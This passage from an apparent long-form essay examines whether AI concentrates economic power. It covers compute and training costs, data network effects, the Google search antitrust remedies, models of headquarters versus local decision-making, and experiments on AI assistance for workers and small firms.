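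A cloud provider could still use its control over computing to hurt a customer that competes with it. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing rival models, could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. That didn't happen. OpenAI now rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, and it signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026. Because several providers compete for large customers, none of them has much to gain by turning away a customer who will pay a rival instead. A contract as large as Anthropic's $121 billion commitment to Google also makes the provider depend on the customer.

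Smaller tenants are in a weaker position, especially when computing is scarce. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. It also estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing three- or fourfold. In a shortage, owners choose whom to serve, and a start-up that wants a few thousand chips for a month is a less attractive customer than a tenant who will sign for ten years. Even if owners are willing to rent to anyone, smaller tenants are shut out when larger ones have taken all the capacity.

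### Old abilities get cheaper

Building the most advanced AI models is getting more expensive, but any given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach as chips improve and developers learn to get the same result from fewer calculations. When Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent.

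The cost of training the best models can rise while the cost of matching any given model falls. In an invented example, the best model this year costs $3 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. Next year a follower can match it for $1 billion. If frontier spending triples over the same period, the leader will by then be spending $9 billion on a better model. The follower gains an ability that nobody had two years earlier, at a third of the original price, but would now need $9 billion rather than $3 billion to match the leader's spending.

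Falling costs are therefore strong evidence against the view that high training costs will keep useful AI scarce, but weaker evidence against the claim that only a few organizations will be able to build the best model at any given time.

### Why there are several firms

Taken literally, the formula F/q + c favours a monopoly, since one firm serving everybody would pay F only once. Competition on price alone would also push the market toward monopoly. If two firms sell identical products and either could serve the whole market, each gains by charging slightly less than the other until the price falls to c. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Neither firm then recovers F, and eventually one runs out of money. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to this, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models.

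They compared it to the early years of internet platforms, when many companies lost money for years in the hope of being the one that survived. But they noted that people join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a chatbot is about as useful to its first user as to its billionth, so a lead in users is easier to lose.

The number of developers a market can support can be roughly calculated. Let M be what customers pay in a year, minus the cost of serving them. If each developer must spend F a year, at most M/F of them can break even. With M at $50 billion and F at $10 billion, that is five developers. If F then triples, the market can support only three if M doubles, but six if M quadruples. Korinek and Vipra describe the same opposing effects. Rising training costs push the market toward monopoly, while growth in what AI can do pushes the other way, and they did not know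 which would be faster.

Two years later, M had grown enormously. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year. Yet the company was roughly breaking even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A company with a secure monopoly would normally be much more profitable, although a firm growing this quickly also spends ahead of its income.

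Limited capacity also helps other firms, because a developer with the best model can't take the whole market if it lacks the chips to serve it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could lose customers to competitors if it has too little computing capacity. Customers also leave when a rival's model is better. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to a period of problems with the quality of its models, at a time when OpenAI had released an impressive one.

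Finally, some competitors don't have to break even on AI. Google and Meta can pay F out of advertising revenue. xAI reached the top three on a popular ranking of chatbots within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". The cost of computing keeps the number of frontier developers small, which makes the market an oligopoly. But those developers compete fiercely, and the cost has not given any one of them a decisive lead.

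### What could leave one firm in front

A monopoly would emerge most directly if F outgrew M. Epoch AI's figures suggest a limit to this, because frontier computing can't keep quadrupling every year once the leading labs use most of the world's supply. To sustain that pace, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Slower growth in F would make it easier for second-tier firms to keep competing, but by then the leaders might control most of the chips.

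Korinek and Vipra identify another route, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and run research. A leader whose private model is better than anyone else's may improve faster, which widens its lead and speeds it up again. The loop weakens if each advance is harder to find than the last, or if rivals soon get tools that are nearly as good. Anthropic warned in its prospectus in November that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company went further in the original filing, claiming it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close this loop. If several companies close it at about the same time, they may keep competing, but at a faster pace.

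The owners of computing power could also stop renting it to their rivals. Today they would lose a great deal of revenue by doing so. Refusing to rent would become more attractive if an owner's own lab had a clear lead, because the owner might then earn more by running its own model on its chips than by renting them out.

A slump in demand for AI would threaten the labs that rent computers before the cloud companies that own them. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the bottom tenth of the outcomes it considers possible, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If demand fell below that forecast, Anthropic would owe tens of billions of dollars for computers it had no use for, while Google would still have its advertising business and its data centres. The most likely buyer for a struggling lab would be one of the cloud companies it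 rents from. In a small precedent in March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai that year. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying at the frontier played an important part in all three.

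## Does more data lead to a lasting advantage?

Many people expect data to protect the leading AI companies even if the cost of computing doesn't, because a newcomer with enough money can rent computers but not years of experience with customers. They expect a product with more users to collect more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. Economists call this loop a data network effect. If it is strong enough, a small early lead grows until no competitor can close it.

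A company with more users can collect more data, use it to improve its product, and so attract more users, but this loop can break at several points. Using the product has to generate data that would help improve it, and the company must have the right to train on that data. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't train on their business customers' data by default. The new data also has to improve the product noticeably even if the company already has plenty, and competitors must be unable to get equally good data elsewhere. Finally, customers have to care enough about the improvement to switch.

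### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of learning from customers. Across-user learning pools many customers' data to improve the product for all of them. If one driverless car brakes too late for a cyclist, its maker can correct the whole fleet. Within-user learning uses a customer's own data to improve the product for them as they keep using it. Oxera's *Is knowledge power?* gives the example of a smart thermostat that adjusts to its household's habits.

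Across-user learning favours the company with the most customers. But a small company can learn as much about each of its customers as a large one can, so within-user learning favours whichever company had a particular customer first. Suppose an assistant that knows your habits saves you $10 worth of time a month, and a new one would need six months to learn them. A rival would have to offer about $60 of extra value to make switching worthwhile. The two companies compete on equal terms for someone who has never used an assistant.

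The benefits of more data usually run out sooner than those of an ordinary network effect, according to Hagiu and Wright (2021) in *Data-enabled learning*. A social network with a hundred million members still becomes more valuable when another joins. In speech recognition, by contrast, better AI and public datasets mostly removed the need for a company's own customer recordings. Hagiu and Wright think people exaggerate how far data locks customers in because they confuse the benefits of data with network effects.

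### How quickly the returns diminish

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to the results. It is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after a model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The last term, B/D^0.28, is the part of the error that more data can remove.

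In the Chinchilla scaling law, doubling the training data multiplies the part of a model's loss due to limited data by 2^−0.28, which cuts it by about 18 percent. The next doubling cuts what is left by another 18 percent but takes twice as much new text. Halving this part of the loss takes nearly twelve times the data. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.16 out of a total loss of 1.94. Doubling the data would have lowered the total by only about 1.5 percent, although a small drop in loss can still make a model noticeably more capable.

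Later estimates differ. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got a data exponent of about 0.37, which means that doubling the data shrinks the data term by about 23 percent. Developers have also changed their methods a great deal since 2022, but returns diminish with either exponent.

The exponent also gives a rough idea of how strongly the loop could reinforce itself. Even if all of a model's training data came from its users, gaining 10 percent more users would reduce the data term by a little under 3 percent. If each 1 percent fall in this error attracted 1 percent more users, the original 10 percent would bring in nearly 3 percent more, those would bring in less than 1 percent, and total growth would level off at about 14 percent. Growth would continue without limit only if each 1 percent fall attracted more than about 3.6 percent more users.

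For general text, the loop is weaker still, because most training data comes from public sources such as Wikipedia, not from users. Having more customers doesn't give a company more of this public data.

But the formula describes an average over many kinds of text. A developer may have trillions of tokens of ordinary English and almost nothing about faults in a particular make of turbine, so the first thousand repair reports could help a lot. If the turbine's manufacturer keeps them private, competitors can't collect them from the web. Fresh data can also give an advantage. Records of what people searched for an hour after an earthquake are most useful that day, so a company that gathers data slowly can't catch up by collecting for longer.

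### Data that competitors might not get

Feedback on AI agents' work is the most promising source of a lasting advantage. When a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex changes a program, the company running it can often see whether the program's tests pass and whether the user keeps the change. The company can then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make the agent more likely to repeat the steps that led to success. The developer of an open-weight model sees much less of this feedback because other people run the model on their own computers. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate open-weight models.

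Competitors can't easily buy these records, but they can produce substitutes by paying programmers to work through similar tasks, building artificial tasks that a computer can check, or training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). There is good evidence that the feedback improves products. Cursor, a coding tool, reported in September 2025 that training on users' reactions had produced a model that made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. There is much less evidence that feedback changes which company leads. Lambert is making a forecast, and he is surprised that the closed models' lead over open ones had not grown by mid-2026.

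Employers hold a second kind of data: contracts, designs, customer histories and the know-how that staff write down. Catalini argues in *Intelligence wants to be free* that companies can no longer defend models against competitors, and that they should keep the specialized data and feedback their own experts produce. If so, this data would decentralize power, because thousands of companies hold it and could use it with any model they chose. Competitors usually can't buy a company's data, but they may have similar data of their own, as rival banks do with loan records.

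In 2023, the financial information company Bloomberg made the best-known attempt to build a model on such records, training it on a large archive of financial documents gathered over decades. Within months, outside researchers found that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 did better on several financial tests. Companies now more often keep their records in a database and let a model search them as needed. This lets them use the records without giving them to the developer for training, but it's hard to find a case in which the records clearly changed a company's market position.

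Publishers and websites sell a third kind of data. In its 2024 share prospectus, the discussion site Reddit reported licensing deals worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that News Corp's deal with OpenAI that year could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. That is roughly 0.3 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025. A leading developer can easily afford several such deals, but a university or a small start-up can't. Licences therefore add to the fixed cost of competing, but they give leading developers little advantage over one another when sellers license the same data to several of them, as Reddit did with Google and OpenAI.

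Google may have a data advantage that competitors can't easily buy. Websites want to appear in its search results, so they are reluctant to block its crawler, the program that reads their pages for both search and AI. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that Google's crawler reads 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI's and 4.8 times as much as Microsoft's. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has an interest in the subject. The figures also don't measure how much the additional pages improve Google's models.

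The last kind is an assistant's memory of its user, the purest form of within-user learning. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations as well as on facts the user asked it to save. OpenAI holds that memory, and a competitor can't buy it. But users can often copy the important parts by asking the assistant to list what it has stored about them and pasting the answer into another assistant. Anthropic began encouraging people to do this in 2025. Years of shared projects and connected accounts are harder to move than a list of preferences. Memory probably makes some people stay, but no public evidence separates its effect from that of habit or satisfaction with the product.

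### The Google search case

An American antitrust suit has made web search the best-documented example of a data loop. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine, under exclusive contracts that covered about half of American searches. A year later, he ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors (Mehta 2025, *United States v. Google LLC*).

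Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) reproduces Judge Mehta's account of Google's feedback loop. User data improves search results, better results attract more users, and more users attract advertisers. Advertising revenue then pays for default placements and other investments that bring in more data. Some of Google's advantage therefore comes from revenue and would survive even if the data became worthless.

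Google collects as much information about searches and clicks in 13 months as Bing, Microsoft's search engine, does in more than 17 years. In a week's sample of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into either engine, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. That split mostly reflects how many searches each engine receives, so it doesn't prove that Google has information Bing can't get. Google receives about 90 percent of American searches and Bing about 6 percent, so if each phrase were typed only once, about 94 percent would appear only on Google.

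The rare phrases do matter, however. Witnesses described an "80-20 problem," in which a newcomer can fairly soon build an index, or database of web pages, that answers 80 percent of queries, but the other 20 percent depend on obscure pages. Mehta also found that a small search engine would improve faster and faster as it gained data, until diminishing returns set in. Newcomers have a harder time under this pattern than under Chinchilla's, where the first data help the most.

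The evidence for chatbots was very different. Google had considered using its search and click data in the main stage of training its Gemini models, but decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Mehta found no sign that the data made Gemini's answers better than its competitors', and left Gemini's training data out of the order. Although Google had the most search data in the world and OpenAI had started with almost none, OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 it had about 85 percent of the American chatbot market, against 7 percent for Gemini.

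Chatbots still need search to look up current information before answering, a technique called grounding. Their makers can therefore apply for Google's data too, and in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta named OpenAI among the established competitors that should have no trouble qualifying. Chatbot makers may not need an index as large as Google's. Tech Policy Press' *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay* points out that Bing operates with an index about a fifth as large, and that a smaller set of good websites may be enough for grounding.

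The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (December 2025) requires Google to sell approved competitors two kinds of data at cost. The first is a single snapshot of its index, which lists web addresses, when Google first saw and last visited each page, and how likely the page is to be spam. Competitors must fetch the pages themselves. The second, which Google must provide at least twice, is the search and click data behind two of its ranking systems. Competitors can also license Google's search results for five years, for up to 40 percent of their US queries in the first year and a declining share after that.

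Critics doubt that requiring Google to share search data is enough. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects in *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* (Tech Policy Press) that competitors would learn when Google last visited a page but not how often it visits, which they need to know to keep their own indexes up to date. European law already requires Google to offer similar data, which it updates every quarter, but few competitors are known to buy it.

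Privacy makes the problem worse, because an unusual search is more likely to identify the person who made it. In 2024 the search engine DuckDuckGo complained that Google's European data left out about 99 percent of queries, including the rare ones that competitors most need. Google, however, is appealing newer European demands to share search data because, it says, they would expose private searches without sufficient anonymization (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

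The American remedy had not begun by May 2026, when Mehta refused Google's request to suspend it during an appeal. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes the judge as agreeing that data sharing was "still months away", so nobody could yet assess the harm. Google must get 45 days' notice before any competitor gains access, so it can ask again. In July the government asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. In October MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported that Google wanted the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Both sides requested a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

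If competitors receive the data and become much better at rare queries, that will be strong evidence that a lack of user data was holding them back. If they don't improve, the result will be harder to interpret, because the data might have been too old or stripped of too much detail to help. Google's market share will be a poor guide in either case, because a competitor could match Google's results and still lose customers to it while Google keeps paying Apple to be the default search engine. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, thinks the remedies can succeed even if Google stays on top.

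## Does AI shift decisions from local managers to headquarters?

Much of a company's knowledge is in the heads of its staff. A café manager knows which supplier delivers late and what the neighbours like to eat on Sundays, which is a good reason to let the manager decide what to order. If software can record that knowledge, headquarters could decide instead.

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for leaving decisions to people on the spot. He said a planning board could never have the information it needed to set prices and production targets for a whole economy, because much of that information is what particular people know about their own time and place, and it is often hard to put into words. He was answering socialists who thought a board with enough information could plan the economy.

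In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) predict that if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, firms will be larger, industries will be more concentrated and local managers will have less autonomy. At a workshop that September, they summed up the principle behind their model as "co-locate knowledge and decision-making", meaning that when knowledge can't be moved, whoever has it must make the decisions.

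### Two cafés and a headquarters

In the model, the managers of two cafés and the headquarters of their chain first agree on who will own each café, including its premises and ovens. Each party then puts in effort that will be useful later, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can list in advance everything a good manager should find out. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Finally, the parties produce something and bargain over the proceeds.

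A manager who owns the café has more reason to learn the trade than one who owns nothing. The owner can threaten to run the café alone when the parties bargain over the proceeds, and learning the trade well makes that threat stronger. The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join.

Who should own the cafés depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second number, α, is the share of the value of their effort, from 0 to 1, that a manager could still get without headquarters' help.

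Suppose first that local knowledge isn't an obstacle. Let v be the value that a little more effort adds when a manager works with headquarters and has only one café to work with. If all three parties cooperate, ownership makes no difference, so that case drops out of the comparison. What remains of a manager's incentive is

- if headquarters owns both cafés: λv/6
- if each manager owns one: v/6 + αv/2

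The one-sixth comes from the one order of arrival, out of six, in which the manager joins headquarters while the other manager is still missing. In three of the six, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone. Managers therefore have a stronger incentive under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Central ownership is then better overall, because headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive when it owns the cafés. To meet this condition at α = 0.2, coordination has to raise the return on effort by more than 60 percent. Central ownership can also be better at a lower λ if headquarters' own effort is valuable enough.

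Suppose, with Hayek, that a café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. If headquarters owns both cafés but reaches a deal with only one manager, it can't use the other café. Owning the cafés therefore no longer strengthens headquarters' incentive, but it still deprives the managers of their fallback. So the managers should own the cafés, however large λ is. More generally, whoever holds knowledge that can't be transferred should own the assets that depend on it.

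### How AI changes the result

AI can make local knowledge transferable. Software can digitize old records, learn from thousands of transcripts what the best employees do, and find patterns in sales that no shopkeeper would notice. Once headquarters can own the know-how along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. This removes Hayek's reason for ruling out central ownership, but two cafés that gain little from joint direction should still belong to their managers.

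AI can also help headquarters use what it receives. A head office with reports from ten cafés may have time to act on only five of them. With N managers and a headquarters that can handle K cafés at once, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and α = 0.2, the second factor is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. The threshold for λ is then

- K = 5: 2 × 1.244 ≈ 2.49
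- K = 10: 1 × 1.244 ≈ 1.24

To meet this condition, coordination must raise the return on effort by about 149 percent if headquarters can handle half its cafés, but only by about 24 percent if it can handle them all. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to keep raising K, the amount headquarters can handle, because models can already take in hundreds of pages at once and find relevant facts in much larger collections.

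### What the model assumes

The assumption that the two managers cannot team up without headquarters is a strong one, since independent shops do form buying groups. If the managers could coordinate their cafés as effectively as headquarters does, the threshold in the two-café case would rise to (1 + 2α)/(1 − α), from 1.6 to 1.75 at α = 0.2 and from 2.5 to 4 at α = 0.5. The version with N managers also assumes that separate owners get no coordination gain through headquarters until all of them take part. Seven franchise owners out of ten could surely share a supplier, so the true threshold may be much higher than 1.24.

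Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI can instead shift decisions to the cafés if it makes headquarters' knowledge transferable to them, though they think coordination will still favour the centre where the cafés depend heavily on one another. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb thinks this shift to the cafés could be common. In a franchise, the knowledge that is hard to copy is often headquarters' understanding of marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local manager does is already written in a manual. A restaurant owner whose AI could forecast demand and manage stock might not need the franchise.

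In the model, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the ten-café example while K rises from 5 to 10, the threshold falls from 2.49 to 1.98, so AI makes central ownership easier to justify on balance. The threshold would have fallen to 1.24 if α had stayed at 0.2. But if headquarters could already handle all ten cafés, a higher K doesn't help, and the rise in α raises the threshold from 1.24 to 1.98. A chain that computerized its operations long ago may therefore have less to gain from centralizing further than one that still runs on phone calls.

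Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give other reasons some decisions may stay local: rare cases that machines handle badly, laws that require a licensed doctor or pilot, and people's preference for a human judge. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but acknowledge that local decisions may work better while conditions are changing fast.

Goldfarb also has "quibbles" about extending this model to command economies, and with good reason. Even if a thousand chains are each run tightly from headquarters, they still form a market in which customers and suppliers can go elsewhere. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued before Hayek that a planner who owned all the factories would have no market prices for them, and so couldn't tell which uses were wasteful. Software that reads every café's records doesn't supply those prices. The model is better evidence about what happens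 inside companies than about Thiel's claim that AI makes communism workable.

### Cookies, Walmart and factories

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest example is from the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that gave each store instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to its Arkansas headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 it had a system that generated each store's orders automatically, while central managers chose what the store would stock.

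Decisions clearly moved up to headquarters in both companies, but this was decades before modern AI, and we can't infer from two successful chains how common this is. The retail statistics cover far more businesses. The four largest American retailers' share of the market grew from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent, and businesses with a single shop fell from about half of retail sales and employment in 1977 to a third in 2007. Most of this change also predates modern AI, and the figures measure market concentration rather than local autonomy, since a chain can grow while still letting its local managers choose the stock. The one case that involves a large language model is an experiment in which Anthropic let its model run a small online shop, which failed to make a profit.

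*Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian, uses census data on more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants to compare 2010 with 2015. Predictive analytics is software that uses past data to forecast things like demand or machine failures. Plants that used it delegated fewer decisions, and headquarters chose what data to collect. These plants also became more efficient, according to the Kenan Institute at the University of North Carolina, which fits the idea that companies centralize because it is profitable. The comparison can't rule out that companies already inclined to centralize bought more of the software.

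*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites 2014 work by Bloom and colleagues, which found that information technology decentralizes firms while communication technology centralizes them. An employee with a good database can solve more problems alone, whereas communication tools make it easier to ask the boss. Generative AI works as both kinds of technology, since it can answer a junior employee's question or summarize a thousand employees' work for the chief executive.

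Junior staff seem to use AI heavily. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ChatGPT accounts that employers had bought from OpenAI, which also employed or paid the researchers. Among active users, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same company, and executives sent fewer than average. This suggests that AI is spreading expertise to the bottom of the hierarchy, but message counts don't show whether those workers may act on the answers without a manager's approval.

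### Fewer managers, but whose decisions?

Companies that adopt AI may need fewer layers of management. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, reconstructed the hierarchies of more than 3,100 American public companies from online résumés between 2016 and 2023. They assumed that if people often move from one job to another but seldom back, the second job probably ranks higher. The average company had ten layers, and companies had fewer after adopting AI. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least as strong up to a tenth of the time. They measured adoption by how many of a company's job advertisements asked for AI skills, which captures building AI better than giving staff a chatbot.

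*Firm hierarchy and emerging technologies* (Pieri, Tariq and Vatiero, 2026) found that Italian firms that invested in technologies such as cloud computing, big-data analysis and internet-connected equipment from 2014 to 2021 added layers of management, and that each supervisor had fewer subordinates. One explanation is that supervisors had to learn the new systems themselves, which left them less time for each employee. None of these technologies was generative AI, so the finding doesn't directly contradict Ewens and Giroud, but it is a reason to doubt that better information always flattens a company.

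A flatter company may not be more decentralized, because when a firm removes a regional manager, that manager's decisions can go down to the shops or up to headquarters. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* proposes that the effect of a technology depends on whether it does more to help managers supervise or to reduce their subordinates' need for supervision. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41 percent of employees said their company had cut management layers in the previous year. That figure alone doesn't establish where the decisions went or how much AI contributed to the cuts.

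The payments company Block has gone furthest in publicly proposing to replace middle managers with AI. Munis (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted the end of middle management weeks after cutting 40 percent of the staff. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Roelof Botha, an investor on Block's board, argued that managers slow a company down because information has to pass through them. They proposed a system that keeps "a continuously updated model of an entire business" and uses it to coordinate work (quoted in Payments Dive). Their proposal closely resembles the case in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model where knowledge is transferable and K is high. Block's employees might have fewer bosses and more freedom over how they do their jobs, but whoever sets the system's goals would have far more control than an ordinary chief executive.

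Farach, who works at Microsoft, describes a limit on such plans. Suppose each employee takes up 10 percent of a manager's time, so one manager can supervise ten people. If AI took over all the routine coordination but each employee still needed 2 percent of the manager's time for decisions that only a person should make, the manager could supervise at most 50. By Farach's formula, a company with 10,000 workers would then go from four layers to three. Farach assumes this minimum and doesn't measure it, but a similar limit would apply to headquarters. Even with AI reading everything, headquarters couldn't make every decision unless it let AI make the important ones too.

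### Do firms get bigger?

This matters more for power in large firms, because the head of a three-café chain makes decisions for few people. Large firms have also been the quickest to adopt AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew only among firms with 20 or more employees. A chart in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows much the same pattern by August, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest using AI.

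Chatterji and colleagues found a similar gap among public companies. The median company that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 workers, compared with 424 for the median company that hadn't. But among the buyers, larger companies used it less per employee. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the same census survey, found that 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in no more than three business functions.

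These figures show that big firms adopt AI, but they don't establish that AI makes firms bigger. Among new companies, AI has so far gone with smaller headcounts. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that start-ups built around AI were 25 percent smaller than others of the same age and industry, with a share of managers about 15 percent lower and a hierarchy half a level flatter. Their sample came from Y Combinator, a start-up investor. In a broader sample of companies with venture funding, the difference in size was only 12 percent, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. Simintzi, who studied start-ups exposed to generative AI, expects "not more jobs, but more firms" (UNC Kenan-Flagler, 2026).

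But headcount may be the wrong measure. Kim and Koning's smaller start-ups were worth about as much as their larger peers, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite earlier research in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales, not staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee as a sign of centralization, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralization, because one person could compete with a large corporation. Goldfarb would have the better case if thousands of such companies competed, but if there were only one, and its hundred million customers had nowhere else to go, one person would make a great many decisions.

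## Does cheap expertise favour individuals and small firms?

Someone who starts a company alone has to do its legal work, bookkeeping, design and programming, or pay other people to do it. Large organizations have an advantage here because they have enough work to employ specialists, such as lawyers, full-time. If anyone can buy passable legal, financial and technical help from a chatbot for a few dollars, that advantage should shrink.

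Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, argued in *Power to the people* (2025) that language models were already favouring individuals over organizations. Electricity, computers, flight and GPS started with governments or armies, then spread to large companies and finally to ordinary people, whereas language models reached ordinary people first. He attributed the difference to chatbots being fairly good at nearly every subject but excellent at few. They help a company that already employs lawyers and engineers do its existing work a bit better, but they let an individual, who is an expert in one field at most, do things that used to be out of reach. Old software, security rules and office politics also make it harder for organizations to adopt the models.

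Karpathy's main evidence was that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, which shows how many people had access but not how much they benefited. His argument also depended on nobody being able to pay for a better ChatGPT. He thought this was true at the time, so that Bill Gates used the same model as everyone else, but he expected large organizations and the rich to pull ahead again once money could buy a much better one.

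### The weakest workers gained most

The first large experiments supported the optimists. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices and the least skilled improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced hardly improved, apparently because the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and passed them on.

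Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in writing that year. They gave 453 professionals short assignments from their own line of work, such as press releases and reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who had it took about 40 percent less time, graders rated their work 18 percent higher, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

These results are good news for beginners, but narrowing the gap between workers doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between workers and their employer. The software company chose the assistant and could take it away. If a newcomer with the assistant can nearly match a veteran, the veteran also has less bargaining power over pay.

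### One person with AI against a team of two

A small firm needs AI to do more than speed up its work, because it lacks the colleagues that a large firm would put on the job. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether AI can make up for their absence. In its final version, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a working day on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial person, with or without AI.

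Human evaluators then scored the proposals. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, average quality rose by

- two people without AI: 0.24 standard deviations
- one person with AI: 0.37 standard deviations
- two people with AI: 0.39 standard deviations

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations lifts an average proposal above about 64 percent of those by people working alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. Technical and commercial staff using AI also stopped favouring ideas from their own field. People who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs that included someone who regularly did.

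AI helped the pairs much less, and their improvement could easily be due to chance. This fits Karpathy's argument, since a pair already had both kinds of expertise. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce top proposals. About 15 percent of their proposals ranked in the best tenth, compared with 6 percent for individuals without AI. Individuals with AI showed no clear improvement on this measure.

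AI users were also worse at choosing which idea to pursue. Everyone wrote down five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The AI users still did better overall because their ideas were better to begin with.

The experiment measured proposals, not sales. A sole trader with an equally good idea for a detergent doesn't have Procter & Gamble's laboratories, factories or shelf space, so cheap expertise helps small firms most where expertise was the main thing they lacked.

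### Same advice, different results in Kenya

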